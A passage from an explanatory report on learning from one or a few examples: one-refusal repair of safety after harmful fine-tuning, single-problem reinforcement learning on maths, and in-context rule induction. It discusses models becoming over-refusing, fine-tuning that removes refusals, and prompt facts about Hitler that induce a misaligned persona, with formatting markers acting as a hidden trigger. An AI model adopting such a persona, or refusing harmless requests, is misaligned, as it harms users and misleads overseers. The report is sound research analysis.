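The search mattered less than this suggests, because almost any single refusal prevented most of the harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained damaged copies of Llama 2 on single refusals from 11 specific categories. Without a repair, the model gave harmful answers to 95.2% of the requests. With a single refusal, the rate ranged from 0.6% for one about illegal activity to 16.4% for one about malware, averaging 7.4% across the categories. Three general refusals, including the one about security checks, each lowered the rate to between 0% and 0.3%.

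Fine-tuning on a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered the rate to 15.2%. The sample question for this category is whether to put all of one's retirement savings into cryptocurrency, which is not a request for help with anything harmful. A model that refused to give bomb-making instructions after training on an example like this can't have learned from it how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Either it could already tell them apart, or it had become more inclined to refuse in general.

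In a further test on Llama, Mistral and Qwen, adding more refusals made the models only slightly safer and noticeably lowered their scores on the customer's task. Zhang and colleagues concluded that one example worked best.

### The low-dimensional gradient

They explain the repair by looking at the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every weight to make the refusal more likely. For one weight matrix, the gradient *G* is a matrix of the same size. *Singular value decomposition* splits any matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

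*G* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern links one direction in the layer's input, *v*, to one direction in its output, *u*. Its singular value, σ, measures its strength. If the first few singular values are much larger than the rest, their patterns alone reproduce nearly the whole matrix.

A matrix in these models can have thousands of patterns, but the strongest 20 in the refusal's gradient accounted for 86% to 95% of the total squared strength, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety depends on a few directions, that different refusals push the weights along nearly the same ones, and that these point almost opposite to the change made by harmful training. If so, one refusal would be enough to reverse the damage.

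The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a gradient from any short text has few dimensions. If *x*ₜ is the layer's input at token *t*, and δₜ shows how the loss depends on the layer's output there, the gradient is

*G* = Σ δₜ*x*ₜᵀ

with one term for each token. A text of 50 tokens therefore can't produce more than 50 patterns, whether it is a refusal or a recipe for poached eggs. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for a harmless example, so their measurement doesn't show that safety is special in this respect.

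Their second measurement is more informative. They compared the directions in the gradient from one general refusal with those in the average gradient over the whole candidate set. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 means that the smaller set of directions lies entirely within the larger. But some overlap occurs by chance, and it increases with the number of directions compared. The paper doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance, or the overlap for a harmless example.

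Some of the overlap may also come from the refusals' stock wording. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared gradients for the same four harmful requests paired with different answers. The gradient for a fixed refusal was closer to the gradient for an unrelated fixed sentence (cosine 0.30) than to the gradient for safe answers written for each request (cosine −0.05, or nearly perpendicular). They measured only the model's final output layer, so earlier layers might look different.

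*Safety at One Shot* does not report the angle between the refusal gradient and the harmful update, although its explanation relies on the two being "nearly opposite". Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, provide some evidence against this claim. They compared the weight changes from safety training, harmful training and maths training in five models. The safety and harm directions overlapped more than chance would predict, but they were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar. The overlap measure ignores sign, so two exactly opposite changes would have scored the maximum of 1. However, these changes came from training on thousands of examples, and a single refusal might behave differently.

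The strongest support for the explanation comes from editing the weights directly. Zhang and colleagues computed the refusal's gradient, kept its 20 strongest directions, and added them to a damaged model's weights in a single step. This restored safety to about its original level, so a small edit is enough, even if the directions it uses aren't specific to safety.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps needed depends on how many directions matter, not on the model's size. In line with this, training converged within ten passes for versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The proof covers how fast the model learns the one refusal but doesn't explain why it then refuses other requests.

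Further fine-tuning may quickly undo a repair that a model learned quickly. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 harmful requests with fixed refusals, mixed with 9,000 harmless instructions. After further training on 10,000 harmless instructions, the share of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80%. When they replaced the fixed refusals with safe answers that explained what was wrong with each request, the share rose from 35% to 61%. *Safety at One Shot* doesn't test whether its repair lasts through more fine-tuning, though a company could repeat the repair after each round.

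### Did the models start refusing too much?

Out of 330 requests, the repaired Llama gave 5 fewer harmful answers than the original, Mistral 24 fewer and Qwen 7 fewer. The differences for Llama and Qwen are small, but the rate of harmful answers ended below its original level after every kind of fine-tuning in the main experiment, harmful or harmless. The repair seems to have made the models slightly less likely to give harmful answers than the originals.

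This would be an improvement if the models still answered harmless requests as before. But the one example also fits the rule "refuse everything", and a milder rule, such as refusing anything that sounds risky, would produce the same figures. Researchers can test for this with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a good photo. XSTest is a standard collection of such questions, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use it or any similar test. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares repair methods by whether their papers report over-refusal and general ability together with safety, and leaves the entry for this method blank. Li and colleagues left the question to future work.

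The ordinary tasks show that the model doesn't refuse everything, since it can still solve maths problems. They are a poor test of milder over-refusal, because a maths problem or a dialogue to summarise seldom sounds dangerous.

Over-refusal appears once in the paper, in an appendix on the direct weight edit. Zhang and colleagues scaled the edit by different factors. Below 0.8, many harmful answers remained, and between 1.0 and 1.2 the repair worked well. Above 1.2, task performance fell rapidly because the model was rejecting harmless requests. The directions that restore refusal can therefore also cause too much of it, and the safe range is narrow. Ten passes of ordinary training may stay within that range, but nobody has tested this with borderline questions.

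Overshooting would be hardest to see in Mistral. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that the original model explicitly refuses only 16% to 18% of the requests in AdvBench, another collection of harmful instructions. Yet the classifier in *Safety at One Shot* classified most of the original model's answers to HEx-PHI as harmless. The two sets of requests differ, but the original Mistral probably often answered harmful requests safely instead of refusing them. If the repair replaced those safe answers with "Sorry, I can't help you", the rate of harmful answers wouldn't show it.

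Experiments with more examples suggest that fine-tuning on one refusal would also make a model refuse some harmless questions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on bare refusals, which give no reason. The model still answered 48% of harmless XSTest questions after training on 256 refusals, but only 16% after 2,048. When it was trained on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal sentence, it answered more than 70% at 256, 512 and 1,024 examples. The trend suggests that training on a single refusal would cause fewer refusals of harmless questions than training on hundreds, but the refusal in *Safety at One Shot* is also a bare one.

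The wording of the training question could matter too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that harmless phrases in refused requests, such as "Can you help me", can become associated with refusal. The one training question begins with "How can I", as many harmless questions do. This opening is a spurious feature, like the French in the lock example, and a tester could check for its effect by asking the same harmless questions with and without it.

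Including ordinary examples in the training probably helps. When Li and colleagues trained their own repair on thousands of refusals and nothing else, the model's MMLU score fell from 68% to 25%, which is what guessing would give, and the model kept repeating the same few tokens. Ten passes over one refusal is far too little training to cause that collapse, but it also gives the model no example of a question it should answer. Adding one harmless question about computer security, with a normal answer, would provide that example.

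## Reinforcement learning on one maths problem

For the repair with one refusal, Zhang and colleagues supplied the exact words the model should write. Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, giving the model one maths problem and its final answer and leaving it to write its own solutions. After training on one such problem, a small model's score on a standard maths test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Much of that gain came from learning to finish an answer properly, and it is harder to establish how much came from better mathematics.

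### Scoring the model's own attempts

The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can check the result. Wang and colleagues mostly used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, eight in this case.
2. A program gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if its result matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
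3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group by computing the *advantage*, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If seven are right, the single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

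The training objective also had two smaller terms. One kept the model close to its original version. The other encouraged varied answers by rewarding *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Each training step used a batch of 128 copies of the problem, with a group of eight answers for each copy.

### A problem with an inaccurate answer key

The problem Wang and colleagues studied most closely is about wind on a sail. The pressure *P* is proportional to the sail's area *A* and to the cube of the wind's velocity *V*, so *P* = *kAV*³. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet of sail. The task is to find the wind velocity that produces 32 pounds of pressure on 4 square feet. The first set of numbers gives *k* = 1/256, so *V*³ = 2,048 and *V* is about 12.699.

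The answer key says 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. The untrained model could already solve the problem, giving 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. Because the reward depended on matching the key, training taught the model to replace 12.7 with 12.8.

This rounding error is a spurious feature of the example, but it doesn't seem to have hurt the model's performance on other problems. When Wang and colleagues corrected the answer key to 12.7, the model's best score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 73.4%, compared with 74.8% with the original key.

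### How far the improvement spread

The headline result came from a different problem, about a circle through three points and a line that cuts it. Training on this problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six maths benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on the full pool of 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on the wind problem gave slightly lower scores, 72.8% and 35.0%.

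Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported scores for the version with the best average on these same six benchmarks. This probably slightly inflates the scores of all the trained models, including those trained on the larger set.

They also tried the wind problem on other models. The table shows the average over the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Wind problem | 1,209 problems |
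|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Training on the wind problem alone produced 95% of the gain from the larger set in the first model, and between 59% and 87% in the other models. Wang and colleagues chose the problem because of how the first model's accuracy on it varied during a preliminary run, so it may suit that model better than the others.

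Training on one problem also improved scores on other topics. The wind problem is algebra, but it raised the first model's score on number theory from 24.2% to 79.0% and on geometry from 39.0% to 56.1%. A problem's topic was a poor predictor of where it would help most. One number theory problem raised the number theory score to only 66.1%, while a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%.

The gains outside mathematics were smaller. On ARC, a collection of school science questions, training on the circle problem raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easy set and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the hard set. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered the easy score to 42.2% and left the hard score almost unchanged at 29.9%. The hard set has about 1,170 questions, so a rise of three points could be due to chance.

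### Gains after the problem is solved

The model was already getting the training problem right almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. With the wind problem, the average over the six benchmarks rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the circle problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*.

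According to Wang and colleagues, the model can keep learning from a problem it has already solved because the entropy term keeps it producing new versions of the solution, a few of which are wrong. A group of eight right answers has no effect on the weights, but at 99.5% accuracy about five of the 1,024 answers in a step are wrong. Only a few of the 128 groups then affect the weights, but the wrong answer in each has a large negative advantage. Training may therefore discourage new ways of reasoning that fail on this problem.

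Their experiments partly support this account. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more varied answers during training added another 0.8. But these results show only that variety helps, and Wang and colleagues only conjecture that the solved problem filters out bad strategies.

After about 1,400 training steps on the wind problem, the model's solutions to it turned into gibberish, with correct calculations scattered among fragments of code and words from several languages. The same happened with the circle problem after about 1,800 steps. The reward depends only on the result, so nonsense in the working doesn't lower it.

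The gibberish didn't spread to the test problems. At step 1,860, the model still solved them in readable text and scored 74% on MATH500. Late in training, it also used words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often in its test answers, while training on the 1,209 problems made such words slightly less common. A developer who read only the test answers couldn't have told that the model had badly overfitted to its one example.

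### How much was format?

A marking program can give credit only if it can find the result. The prompt included an instruction to put the result in a box, using a standard typesetting command, but before reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so in only 60% of its answers on MATH500. Learning to use the box could therefore raise the model's score without improving its mathematics.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any result the program could read, right or wrong. In another run, they reduced the wind problem to its hardest step, calculating the cube root of 2,048. In a third, they removed the reward and kept only the entropy term.

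| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Wind problem, entropy term only, 20 steps | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Wind problem, reward for a readable result | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Cube root only, reward for matching the key | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| Wind problem, reward for matching the key | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Rewarding format alone produced 80% of the wind problem's gain on MATH500 and two thirds of its average gain. Format also accounted for most of the gain from the larger set, where rewarding it alone raised the MATH500 score to 65.0%. It is less surprising that one problem could match 1,209, because the model could have got most of the improvement in both cases from almost any maths problem.

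However, "format" covers more than putting the result in a box. Wang and colleagues used another model, QwQ-32B, to look for the right result anywhere in each answer. It found one in 35.8% of the untrained model's answers, about the same as the 36.0% that the marking program accepted. So the untrained model wasn't losing marks by leaving correct results outside the box. Up to 40% of its answers on MATH500 ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching a result. Learning to finish a solution makes the model more useful, even if its mathematical ability hasn't improved.

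The rest of the gain is better evidence of improved reasoning. The model boxed its answers about equally often under both rewards, but when rewarded for matching the answer key it scored 7.4 points higher on MATH500 and 5.8 points higher on average. The cube root was the step where the untrained model usually went wrong, yet training on this step alone improved scores little more than a format reward did. The full problem also requires the model to set up an equation and find a constant, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this gives it more ways of reasoning to explore.

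### Training with no reward, or the wrong one

The most surprising result in the table came from training without a reward. The entropy term only makes the model's choice of words more varied, but 20 steps of training with it raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. With further training, the model's output became random and its score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain also came from better formatting, but they left a proper test to future work.

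For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training without a reward worked at least as well as normal training on the wind problem. Ten steps with only the entropy term raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 47.8%, while normal training on the wind problem raised it to 45.8%. Its average scores were 19.5% with only the entropy term and 19.0% with normal training. These results give no reason to think that Llama learned anything from the content of the problem.

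Changing the answer key helps show what the reward contributed in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With the original key, 12.8, the best MATH500 score was 74.8%. With an absurd key, 929725, the score was 64.4%. The model never earned a reward in that case, so only the entropy term could have much effect. With 4 as the key, the score was 57.0%. The untrained model sometimes answered 4, so training could reward the faulty solutions that led to that answer until the model gave it nearly every time.

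By this measure, training with a nearly correct answer key raises the MATH500 score by about ten points, and training with a wrong answer that the model can reach lowers it by about seven. The model therefore learned something from which of its solutions earned the reward. These figures are imprecise because they come from single runs and use the best saved version of the model from each.

Wrong answer keys in the larger set had a milder effect. When Wang and colleagues gave random wrong keys to 60% of the 1,209 problems, the average score fell from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 problems still had correct keys.

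### A disputed starting point

The measured gain also depends on the score before training. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other evaluations did. Wang and colleagues reported 51.0% on MATH500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while three other groups measured about 64%. If 64% is right, training on the wind problem, which took the model to 79.2%, raised its score by 15 points rather than 28.

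A commenter on the post objected that better settings might raise the trained model's score too, leaving the difference unchanged. Only a test of the trained and untrained models under the same settings would settle this. Chandak and colleagues replied that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained models. Wang and colleagues say that theirs is public, so someone could run this test for the one-problem result. The dispute is about how large the gain was. The format experiments fit Chandak and colleagues' broader point that if better settings can produce the same improvement, training may not have taught the model to reason.

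*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on many problems with deliberately bad rewards. Random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points and rewards for incorrect answers raised it by 24.6, compared with 24.4 for training on one example and 28.8 for correct rewards. The bad rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. A large gain in a Qwen maths model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything specific from the training example.

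### Where one problem isn't enough

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Mirage or Method?* whether the effect depends on what the model can already do. They measured this ability by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. A model with a low ordinary score can still have a high pass@k if it often gets the right answer within several attempts.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on a single example, which was a maths problem for the maths tests and a puzzle for the logic tests. They chose both examples by Wang and colleagues' method. The table gives some of the scores in percent, and "Full" means training on the whole dataset. "Operation" and "Logic" are two parts of a reasoning test called KOR-Bench, SynLogic is a collection of 35 kinds of puzzle, and BBH is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

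| Test | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: one | Qwen: full | Llama: untrained | Llama: one | Llama: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |
| Logic | 8.0 | 8.0 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| BBH | 45.2 | 39.9 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 49.1 |

One example helped where pass@k was already high, which was in mathematics for Qwen and on Operation for both models. Elsewhere it had no effect or made the model worse. The full dataset brought large gains on those tasks, so the models were able to learn them. The lower scores on BBH and Llama's drop of almost ten points on Logic are side effects that a maths test wouldn't detect.

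The logic results in the table have a serious weakness: Qwen's initial success rate on the chosen puzzle was zero, so at first the puzzle couldn't produce any useful reward. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on two easier puzzles. Qwen initially solved one in five of 16 attempts and the other in one of 16. Both models learned these puzzles within a few dozen steps and improved on others of the same type, but not on the other types in SynLogic. This is better evidence than the table that the effect has limits, because the models had successes to learn from and the improvement still stayed within one type of puzzle.

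The example may have contributed little even to the gains on Operation. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen with random rewards, and its Operation score rose from 27.2% to 53.6%. As with the one-refusal repair, training seems mostly to have made the model use an ability it already had.

Some of Qwen's strength in mathematics may also come from having memorised parts of the test. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But neither model could complete any of the Operation questions this way, and training on one example still helped on those questions. So the effect doesn't require prior exposure to the test, though such exposure may inflate the MATH500 figures.

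Studies disagree about how much the choice of example matters. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen scored 65.2% on MATH500 after training on the selected maths problem, and 58.7% or 63.0% after training on a randomly chosen one. For Llama, the choice made almost no difference. A different group, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), found in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* that choosing well helped when only a few examples were available. Their method favours problems that change the model's activations most between the start and end of its reasoning, and needs no answer keys. It beat several simpler ways of choosing, both in mathematics and on medical questions with the newer Qwen3-1.7B.

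### Results from 2026

The strongest case for a broad effect comes from *One Sample to Rule Them All*, in which Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one problem at a time and tested it on subjects from physics to literature. Training on each of seven existing maths problems raised the model's average score from 6.4% to between 23.8% and 29.2%, and training on a problem written by an AI model raised it to 30.8%. Training on thousands of maths problems gave only 19.5%, and a selected set of over a thousand gave 25.0%.

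Format probably explains much of the rise here too. The untrained model scored 5.1% in biology, less than guessing would give on multiple-choice questions, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The comparison with the larger sets is more informative, because those also gave the model plenty of practice at finishing its answers. Li and colleagues found that the larger sets led to overfitting on maths, while training on a single problem gave steadier results in other subjects. However, one geometry problem lowered the maths score from 20.4% to 15.5%.

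The best of their problems asks how many photons of violet light it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The answer key gives two, but with the values in the problem, the bonds require 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply about 598.5, so the answer is strictly three. Like the wind problem, this is a very effective example with a slightly wrong key. A solution can get almost every step right and still reach the answer in the key, which may be enough for the training to work.

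*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six problems from MATH500, one at a time, without an answer key. It rewarded answers according to the model's own confidence in them. The answers with the highest rewards were mostly wrong, and training reinforced them. Even so, the model went from wrong to right on two problems it hadn't trained on. According to the paper, training made the model more likely to give the answer it already favoured, which helps when that answer is correct. Two test problems are very few, but the result shows that a model can improve on other problems without learning to solve the one it trains on.

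Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, which gives more detailed feedback. The model still writes its own answers, but a better-trained teacher model supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point. With 1,000 steps on the same maths problem, distillation improved the test score more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. The reward became useless once nearly all the answers in each group were right, while the teacher's feedback continued to help. The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had also done worse after about 100 steps on the wind problem in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Post-saturation generalization may therefore depend on the model.

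Fu and colleagues also suggest why one problem can replace so many. They sorted the points that a model passes through while reasoning into 200 clusters, using the teacher's activations. Attempts at a single problem reached 71.5% of the clusters that training on about 17,000 problems reached. They then removed the problem and started the model from an empty question followed by the marker that opens its reasoning. Distillation worked about as well as with the full set of real problems. When a teacher provided the feedback, the example did little more than start the model reasoning. Removing the problem would be harder in reinforcement learning, which needs a result to check.

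Studies that train on many problems disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever adds new ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through 13 stages of training on arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed the same, and the only detectable change was at the final answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that training on problems a model could learn didn't improve its reasoning on those it couldn't.

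*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. During training, a model became able to solve some problems it had failed in all of 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve others. After training on only the hardest problems, the model could solve more of the difficult test problems within 256 attempts than before. A designer with just one example would struggle to use this, because a problem the model always fails produces no reward. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem that it almost never solved, its MATH500 score still rose by 9 points, but this was less than it gained from the entropy term alone.

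## A few examples in a prompt

Training on one maths problem worked largely by bringing out what a model could already do. A model's existing knowledge also strongly influences which rule it follows when it sees examples in a prompt. In experiments from 2026, the examples also affected which character a model played. When the prompt included harmless facts about Hitler's life, the model answered questions about gender roles and ruling the world differently.

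### Sentiment or topic?

To find out which of two rules a model tends to follow, researchers can give it examples that fit both. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight positive film reviews labelled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, so a model could get every label right by using either sentiment or topic.

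A positive review of a restaurant is a disambiguation test for this prompt, because the sentiment rule labels it 1 and the topic rule labels it 0. The two rules agree on every example in the prompt and disagree on every test item. Si and colleagues used 1,200 test items and counted how often the model's label followed each rule. Each label matches exactly one rule, so the two shares add up to 100%. A share near 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that guessed would produce it too.

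The newer version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, had some training in following instructions. It labelled 92.4% of the test reviews by sentiment and 7.6% by topic. When the competing feature was the review's length, capital letters or final punctuation mark, the model labelled by sentiment at least 98% of the time.

Si and colleagues then tried four ways to make the model use the other feature. They added an instruction that named the feature, replaced the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", added a sentence after each example to explain its label, or replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the wanted rule. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the wanted feature instead of sentiment.

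| Wanted feature | Ambiguous examples only | Instruction | Meaningful labels | Explanations | Eight disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8% | 99% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Length | 1% | 19% | 72% | 57% | 24% |
| Capital letters | 2% | 38% | 13% | 44% | 44% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | about 15% | 3% | 50% | 2% |

One sentence of instruction switched the model from sentiment to topic. For punctuation, even eight examples that contradicted the sentiment rule had almost no effect. In the lock example at the beginning of the report, a single poached egg reduced the probability of "refuse questions in French" to zero, but one contradicting example clearly does not have that effect on a real model.

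It seems more likely that the model didn't notice the punctuation than that it treated some of the labels as mistakes. If it expected one label in ten to be wrong, each disambiguating example would multiply the odds of the punctuation rule against the sentiment rule by nine, and eight of them would multiply the odds by about 43 million. The model would then favour the sentiment rule only if the punctuation rule had an extremely low prior. The explanations, which pointed out the exclamation mark or full stop in every example, had the largest effect on this feature, although 50% is also what guessing would give. Si and colleagues similarly suspect that some features are hard for the model to recognise.

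The rule a model followed also depended on how OpenAI had trained it. The original version of GPT-3, called davinci, followed sentiment in 56% of the film and restaurant tests and topic in 44%. An instruction to use the topic lowered the topic figure to 22%, while eight disambiguating examples raised it to nearly 100%. On another task, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the competing feature was the kind of source the sentences came from. Given the same examples, davinci followed the source in 88.5% of the tests and text-davinci-002 in only 34.1%.

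### Puzzles with an unintended solution

The GPT-3 models are several generations old. The closest recent test uses visual puzzles instead of reviews. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The models also had to state the rule they found.

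In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. The colours have numbers only because the researchers wrote the grids as text, with a digit for each colour. Claude's rule fits the examples and happens to give the right colour for the new grid, so a test that checked only the answer would mark it correct. Changing which digit stands for which colour would distinguish the two rules.

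In another puzzle, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This rule also fitted every example, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid, which happened to distinguish the two rules.

When the grids were in text form, 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended rule or one that didn't fit the examples. The share was 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure may be too low, because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers. People also saw the grids as pictures instead of digits, and might have used some of the same shortcuts if they had seen digits.

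A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but the output matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues checked. When they ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The figures therefore describe tendencies, and the same few examples can lead one model to different rules on different attempts.

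### When every example has the same answer

A set of examples can also have an accidental feature that no single example has. For instance, a designer who wants refusals might put eight refused requests in the prompt and no answered ones, in which case all eight would fit the rule "refuse everything".

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested this situation with simpler labels. Six models with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters, none trained as assistants, were given eight short descriptions of animals, each followed by "cat" or "dog", and had to label a new description of a dog. Qwen3-8B got 86% right with a balanced mix of labels, 42% with seven "cat" examples and one "dog" example, and none right with eight "cat" examples. The other five models scored 12% or less when all eight labels were the same.

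This looks like a reasonable inference, since "always say cat" fits all eight examples. But the models had also computed the right answer. The activations Liu decoded from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured "dog" almost every time, and the later layers overrode this. In the smaller Pythia-1B, copying the outputs of three attention layers from a run with correct labels restored nearly all of the lost probability of "dog".

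Liu also used five nonsense words as labels, in no particular order. Four models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because a learner should learn nothing from random nonsense. That is only partly right. The labels don't show which animal gets which word, but they are good evidence that the answer will be one of the five words, so a Bayesian learner could reasonably stop saying "dog".

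The evidence for assistants is more limited. Instruction-trained models showed the same effect when they received the examples as plain text, with losses of 52 to 87 points. The usual chat format reduced the loss to 18 points in one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families. For a prompt full of refusals, the jump from 0% to 42% is encouraging because it came from changing just one example. A prompt with a single example can't contain this kind of contrast between examples, although Liu didn't test how strongly one label alone affects a model.

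### Harmless facts about Hitler

All these tests measure which label or output a model produces. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tested whether examples can also change who the model presents itself as. Each example was a question about someone's life with a first-person answer, such as being born in Austria near the German border. The answers described Hitler's birthplace, daily habits and favourite music. None gave his name or expressed a political or moral view.

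Berczi and colleagues put between zero and 32 of these facts before a new question, and asked each question 20 times in separate conversations. Five questions were about the model's identity, such as its name and its mother's name. Five others came from the tests for emergent misalignment, including the questions about ruling the world, gender roles and a dinner party. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the alignment of the other answers from 0 to 100.

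Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers when given about six facts in its prompt, and in nearly all of them when given about 15. The share rose along an S-shaped curve, which the Bayesian model of Bigelow and colleagues fits well. The model's alignment score fell as it identified as Hitler more often.

The size of the fall depends on which of the post's figures one uses:

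| Model and questions | Alignment without facts | Alignment with facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, five main questions | about 92 | about 53 |
| Llama, same questions, 32 facts | not stated separately | 20 to 30 |
| Llama, full set of emergent misalignment questions | about 91 | about 68 |
| Llama, 38 questions on four subjects | about 91 | about 74 |
| GPT-4.1, five main questions | not stated separately | 70 to 80 |

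The first two rows are compatible if 53 was the score with about ten facts and the score kept falling after that, but the post's text doesn't explain the difference. The change was also narrower than the fall from 92 to 53 suggests. The average fell by 17 points on the 38 questions, which included daily life and science. If the five main questions were among these 38, and the number of facts was the same, the average for the other 33 fell by only about 14 points. Berczi and colleagues say that the persona had little effect on many of the questions about AI and society.

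The examples fit both a narrow rule, "give these facts when someone asks about your life", and a broad one, "answer as Hitler would". Llama often followed the broad rule when asked about gender roles, which the narrow rule doesn't cover. The facts are harmful only because of the person they describe together, so a filter that checked each example separately would let them all through.

Formatting could limit the persona to certain questions. Berczi and colleagues put equal numbers of Hitler facts and normal assistant answers in one prompt, and added a marker to the start and end of each Hitler fact. The model identified as Hitler nearly every time when the new question also had the markers, and stayed closer to a normal assistant when it didn't. Moving the markers to the assistant answers reversed the pattern. Dubiński and colleagues had produced a similar hidden trigger by fine-tuning, but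 Berczi and colleagues needed only a few lines of text in a prompt. Someone writing a prompt could create such a trigger by accident if all the examples shared some formatting.

### One example for the Terminator, six facts for Hitler

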